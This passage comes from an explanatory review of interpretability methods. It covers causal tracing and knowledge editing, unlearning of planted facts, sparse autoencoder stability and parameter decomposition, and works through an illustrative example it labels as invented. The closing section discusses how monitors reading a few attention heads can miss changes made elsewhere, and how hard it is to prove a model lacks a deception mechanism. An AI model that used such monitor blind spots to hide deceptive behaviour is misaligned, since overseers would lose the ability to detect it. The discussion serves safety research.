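| Wanda, removing single weights | DBPedia | 1% | 0.99 | no |
| Wanda, removing whole units | DBPedia | 38% | 0.99 | no |

Wanda's result with single weights shows why preserved behaviour is not enough. It agreed with BERT almost perfectly, but its 14 parts were nearly identical copies.

Two image classifiers failed the test, and Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can be decomposed in this way but vision models cannot. That conclusion is too strong, because BERT passed on only one of two tasks and both vision models used the same set of photographs. The results also depend on the search method. When the selection on DBPedia started by favouring large weights, the largest overlap rose from 0.36 to 0.92 and the disagreement rose to 13 per cent.

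Even the successful decomposition may not consist of specialised parts. Each part kept half of the units. Two random halves of a network share, on average, a quarter of its units and together cover three quarters, which gives an overlap of 0.33. The largest overlap between the parts was close to this, at 0.36. The part for one class also disagreed with the original network on 51 per cent of the inputs near its boundary, although the parts' combined answers were mostly right.

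The definition is still useful because it makes the claim that a network has separable parts falsifiable. But it requires only that a suitable decomposition exists. Two quite different selections of units could both satisfy it, so satisfying it does not show that either is the correct one.

### Do many valid divisions mean that none is real?

Several valid divisions can all be real. A building can be divided into heating zones or electrical circuits, and both divisions are real because they describe different things about the building. *Rethinking the senses and their interactions* makes a similar point with the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube facing either of two ways. The same lines fit two inconsistent descriptions because each line can play more than one role. But they don't fit every description, since nobody can see the drawing as a sphere.

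The results of Méloux and colleagues are harder to reconcile in this way, because all their explanations answer the same question. The right conclusion depends on why several explanations still fit the evidence. If they predict different results for an untried experiment, the question is still open. If two circuits can each do the job and the intact network uses both, both are real and neither is the only circuit.

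Some rival explanations might make the same predictions about every possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions. One could then choose the explanation that is more useful for predicting or controlling the network. This is reasonable if control is the goal, but it would not justify claiming that the network uses one algorithm rather than the other. For that claim, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component.

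Some divisions are still better than others. A division has a claim to be real if it predicts the effects of new interventions better than random divisions of the same kind do. Most possible divisions would fail this test. For example, in the networks that judged motion or colour, the subspaces that Saha and colleagues found by training separated the two tasks far better than random ones did.

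## What does this mean for locating and interpreting components?

A researcher who reports that some neurons "do addition" could mean that the neurons contain information about the sum, that the network uses them to add, that it cannot add without them, or that they do nothing else. Each claim needs its own test, and evidence for one can be weak evidence for another.

### Four claims and their tests

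| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present in this part | Probing: train a simple classifier to read it from the part's activity | On new examples, the probe does no better than one trained on shuffled labels |
| The network uses this part | Patching: replace the part's activity with its activity on another input | The answer does not move towards the answer for the other input |
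| The network needs this part | Ablation: remove or overwrite the part's activity | Performance stays the same |
| The part does only this | Cross-task ablation: remove the part during other tasks | Performance on another task falls too |

An invented network shows how some of the first three claims can be true of a unit while others are false. The network outputs the number it is given, and three of its units each hold a copy of that number. The output is the larger of units 1 and 2, and unit 3 has no outgoing connections. When the number is 3, a probe can read it from any of the three units. Patching unit 1 with a 5 changes the output to 5, so the network uses unit 1. But setting unit 1 to 0 leaves the output at 3, because unit 2 still holds the number, so the network doesn't need unit 1. Patching unit 3 has no effect on the output.

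A network can also need a part that carries no information, like the steady cortical input in an earlier example that kept a neuron close to its threshold. Such a part would fail the probing and patching tests, yet removing it could ruin the network's performance on every task.

A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe can't recover the information, which may still be present. Ablating a part may do no harm because other parts compensate, even though the intact network relied on it. A single task can refute the claim that a part does only one thing, but no finite list of tasks can prove the claim.

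### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

Researchers have often changed part of a model to check whether they had located a behaviour correctly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between location and editing in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights.

They located facts by causal tracing. In one example, the model completed "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. The researchers then restored the original activity in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability came back:

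tracing effect = (restored − noised) / (original − noised)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, for example, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

They used an editing method called ROME to make the model give false answers to 652 factual questions that it had answered correctly. ROME changes one table of weights in one layer, and they tried it on nine layers. They scored each edit by how much the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

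At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The correlation would be positive if edits worked best where tracing located the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

The 94.7 per cent probably reflects mainly the poor results at the last layer. The average ROME score was above 96 per cent at every other layer tested, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. This objection applies less to the other experiments. Across several editing methods and goals, including erasing and strengthening facts, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

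Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing can correctly show where information about a fact appears as the model runs without showing where an edit would change the answer.

Later work supports the distinction but doesn't show that the two locations always differ. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared them in two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, tracing and editing success varied across layers in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, edits worked well across a much wider range of layers, and the correlation was 0.33. The traced location can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris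 at layer 12, 16 or 20 for different wordings.

### What a successful edit proves

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a case where the evidence for a location at first looked strong. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where the model represented truthfulness. Adding a fixed signal to those heads made its answers more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads was much less effective.

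Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. The edit to the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as an edit with access to all the heads, but edits to random heads were often just as good. They also edited 24 heads one at a time, and five worked equally well, though none of the five had stood out in the probing test. A successful edit therefore shows that someone can control a behaviour from a location, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour there.

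Location can still matter for editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of locating facts about which sport an athlete plays. One selected the parts of the model with the largest effect on the answer. The other selected the layers where a probe became much better at reading the sport, a sign that the model was looking up the fact there. When the edits targeted individual athletes, those made to the lookup layers held up better when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on some of the old facts. Edits guided by effects on the answer often did no better than changing the whole model. Guo and colleagues suggest that those edits disrupted the steps that turn a fact into an answer but left the fact itself in the model.

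Such explanations are hard to check because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) therefore planted facts in known weights. They divided invented people into six groups and trained models on the people's personal details, letting each group's data change only its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups.

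The researchers scored each method by how often a randomly chosen target weight showed stronger signs of editing than a randomly chosen other weight. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, while a comparison method that was given the correct weights in advance scored 0.915. Yet judging by the model's answers, the existing method removed the addresses almost as well as the comparison method. After the researchers trained the models on other personal details, those edited with the comparison method leaked the fewest addresses. For numerical details, however, the best existing method withstood this training equally well.

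Locating a fact precisely therefore seems to make its erasure more durable in some cases, but the fact's disappearance from the model's answers is poor evidence that it was located precisely. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that facts learned in ordinary training may not be confined to a small set of weights.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and ablations test parts that someone has already proposed. Researchers can also derive candidate parts from the network's activity, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that they train to rewrite the activity h of one layer as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

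h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is called a feature, its strength z is never negative, and b is a constant. Training reduces

squared error of the sum + α × penalty for using many features

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions instead keep only the k strongest features for each input. This is a functional decomposition into directions of activity. It assumes that features add up and that only a few are active at once. It does not show that the network uses a feature, so that still needs patching or ablation.

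The features also depend on choices unrelated to the network, such as the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, several specific features may replace one general feature. A feature for words beginning with L might stop responding to "lion" if that word has its own feature.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their features. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared 30 per cent. Within the same model, larger SAEs overlapped less, while longer training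 increased the overlap.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the closest feature in the other dictionary was almost unrelated to it. Being easy to interpret is therefore not enough to show that a feature is a natural part of the network.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more favourable results. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs on average. Most features reappeared in nearly all of the others or in hardly any. Their SAEs were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's, with 16,384 features each, and their matching rule was less strict, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable.

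Removing stable features did far more damage to the reconstruction of the activity and to the model's predictions than removing unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. They used this ratio because unstable features are active less often. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. This is possible because two dictionaries can describe the same subspace with different directions.

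Researchers may not need dozens of training runs to find the unstable features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that six statistics from a single sparse autoencoder could rank a stable feature above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time. Ranking features by how often they were active worked 61 per cent of the time. But when each input could use 256 features, almost none were stable, however long the training.

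A broader claim may hold even if the individual features are not reproducible. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physics equations. Its measure of causal localisation was stable when researchers retrained the networks, although different SAEs of the same network learned different features.

### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues have developed since 2025, divides a network's weights into components, rather than its activity as SAEs do. The components must add up to the original weights. The network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it reads from and writes to few directions of activity.

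An invented layer with two inputs and two outputs shows what this objective favours:

output 1 = 2x₁ + x₂

output 2 = x₁ + 2x₂

One way to divide the layer's four weights is into two components. Component A adds 1.5(x₁ + x₂) to both outputs, and component B adds 0.5(x₁ − x₂) to output 1 and subtracts the same amount from output 2. If the two inputs are always either equal or opposite, the layer needs only one component at a time. For example, when both inputs are 1, component A gives the correct outputs of 3 and 3, and component B adds nothing.

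If only one input is ever active at a time, however, both A and B contribute to every answer. A better division then puts the weights from x₁ in one component and those from x₂ in the other. Both divisions add up to the same weights, so which one is better depends on the inputs. Parameter decomposition is therefore a functional decomposition, even though its elements are weights. In a toy network, an experimenter can choose the inputs and check whether the method finds the expected components, but nobody knows which components to expect in a language model.

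Developers can also try to create separate parts during training. They divide the network structurally, for example by reserving weights as in *LACUNA*, and rely on training to give each part its function. The reserved weights in *LACUNA* were not exclusive to personal details, since ordinary text could still change all of them. Béna's networks also became more modular in their wiring without dividing their functions. Designed parts therefore need the same tests as those researchers discover.

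Separation can still be useful. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models using the same data and three unlearning methods. Models with less entangled representations kept more of their other knowledge for the same amount of forgetting.

### Testing a claimed addition component

Suppose a researcher claims that 200 neurons in the middle layers of a language model are its component for adding two-digit numbers. The results in this example are made up, but the tests would work on a real model.

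It helps to first decide what kind of claim this is. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: what a system computes, what steps and representations it uses, and what physical parts carry them out. For example, a cash register computes sums, but it could represent the numbers in decimal or binary, and it could be built from gears or a chip. The claim about 200 neurons concerns the physical parts, not the steps or representations they use to add.

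The researcher should also choose the unit of analysis before seeing the results, because the studies by Han and by Bhandari suggest that results can differ between neurons, attention heads and whole layers. The researcher can select neurons using one set of sums and test them on another, so that the selection doesn't just reflect quirks of the first set.

Probing for the sum can mislead, because a simple probe that can read each of the two numbers separately can also add them itself, even if the network has not yet done so. One check is to probe for a quantity the task does not require, such as twice the first number plus the second. If this is just as easy to read as the sum, then reading the sum is no evidence that the network has added the numbers.

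Patching can help distinguish whether the 200 neurons carry the sum or the numbers that go into it. Both 37 + 45 and 40 + 42 equal 82. If the neurons carry only the sum, copying their activity from the second problem to the first should leave the answer at 82. If they carry only the second number, the answer should change to 37 + 42, or 79. The researcher also needs pairs with different sums, because patching neurons that the network ignores would also leave the answer at 82.

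To ablate the neurons, the researcher replaces their activity with their average activity, then does the same to 200 randomly chosen neurons from the same layers with similar activity levels. This comparison helps distinguish a specific effect from general damage.

| Task | Intact model | Claimed neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in digits | 98% | 31% | 95% |
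| Addition in words | 94% | 38% | 91% |
| Subtraction in digits | 96% | 44% | 93% |
| Copying a two-digit number | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Verb agreement | 97% | 96% | 96% |

The model needs these neurons for addition, whether the numbers are written as words or digits. It can still copy numbers without them, so they do not simply read or write numbers. But losing them impairs subtraction almost as much as addition, so it would be misleading to call them an addition component.

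Addition and subtraction might still use different directions of activity in the same neurons. Both tasks have known answers, so the researcher can train a map as Saha and colleagues did for their recurrent networks. The training adjusts the map until a simple readout can answer each task from its own block of coordinates. Suppose that reordering the neurons does not separate the tasks but a rotation does:

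| Removed | Addition | Subtraction | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 96% | 99% |
| Addition subspace | 42% | 91% | 97% |
| Subtraction subspace | 93% | 45% | 98% |

The result is now a double dissociation between subspaces, provided that random maps and shuffled answers do not also produce it. Copying is a useful extra check because the researcher did not train the map on it. The more precise claim is about directions of activity, and a list of neurons would not express it.

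### Other seeds and later checkpoints

A component found in one trained model might have arisen there by chance. If the researcher can train a small model several times with different seeds, the sensible test is to repeat the whole search in each copy and see whether it finds a subspace with similar effects. The search has to be repeated because neuron 12 in one copy has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another.

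Neurons keep their identities between checkpoints (saved copies of one model at different stages of training), but their functions can change. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits while fine-tuning two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. The circuits changed considerably even for tasks the models already did well. Parts of the attention heads changed more than the feed-forward parts.

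This also limits how well a located circuit can guide further training. For arithmetic, Chen and colleagues trained only the 800 components in the original circuit. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components. A circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning was a better guide.

Some apparent movement may come from the choice of examples. Chen and colleagues therefore compared circuits from different random samples of the data at the same stage of training. The researcher in the addition example could do the same with two sets of sums. If the difference between checkpoints was clearly larger than the difference between samples, and only then, the researcher could conclude that the component had moved.

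A careful final claim might be that, in one checkpoint, a subspace in the middle layers carries the sum of two-digit numbers, and that removing it lowers performance by 56 points on addition but only 5 on subtraction and 2 on copying. The researcher would also report how many retrained models and later checkpoints showed the same pattern, and note that nobody had tested longer numbers or word problems. This claim is narrower than calling the subspace "the model's addition component", but another researcher could check every part of it.

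### How much localisation is enough?

Partial localisation can be enough for some purposes. A monitor that warns users when a model is about to make an arithmetic error needs only a reliable signal of the error. It could read that signal from a part that the model doesn't use, or one that also serves many other functions. Correcting a fact requires an edit that works and does little damage, and Hase and colleagues found that edits at many locations can meet the first requirement. Results from Guo and colleagues and from Boglioni and colleagues suggest that erasing a fact so that nobody can recover it is more demanding.

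Wang and Veitch point out that changes in unrelated places can alter the same behaviour. A monitor that reads 16 attention heads may therefore miss a change elsewhere, even if it has passed a test, so developers would have to test it again after each round of training.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a system's parts work together, because explanations of particular decisions are not enough to predict what it will do with unfamiliar inputs. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which could classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this problem, but researchers who studied the model's internal organisation explained it by finding neurons that respond both to images and to written words.

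The example supports looking inside models, but it gives weaker support to the claim that safety requires an account of the whole system, since finding a few neurons was enough to explain this failure. The case for a fuller account is stronger when the goal is to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability or will never behave in a certain way. Showing that a model has no mechanism for deception requires a search that would find any such mechanism, while one well-tested component can be enough to show that it has one.

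Paulo and Belrose note that some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check claims such as "a model will never lie". Their results make this difficult, because each SAE leaves out interpretable features that another finds. Even a complete list would not be enough if the behaviour could arise from a new combination of harmless features. Someone making such a safety claim would need to say which inputs and mechanisms the search covered, and test whether the search could find a mechanism that another team had planted.
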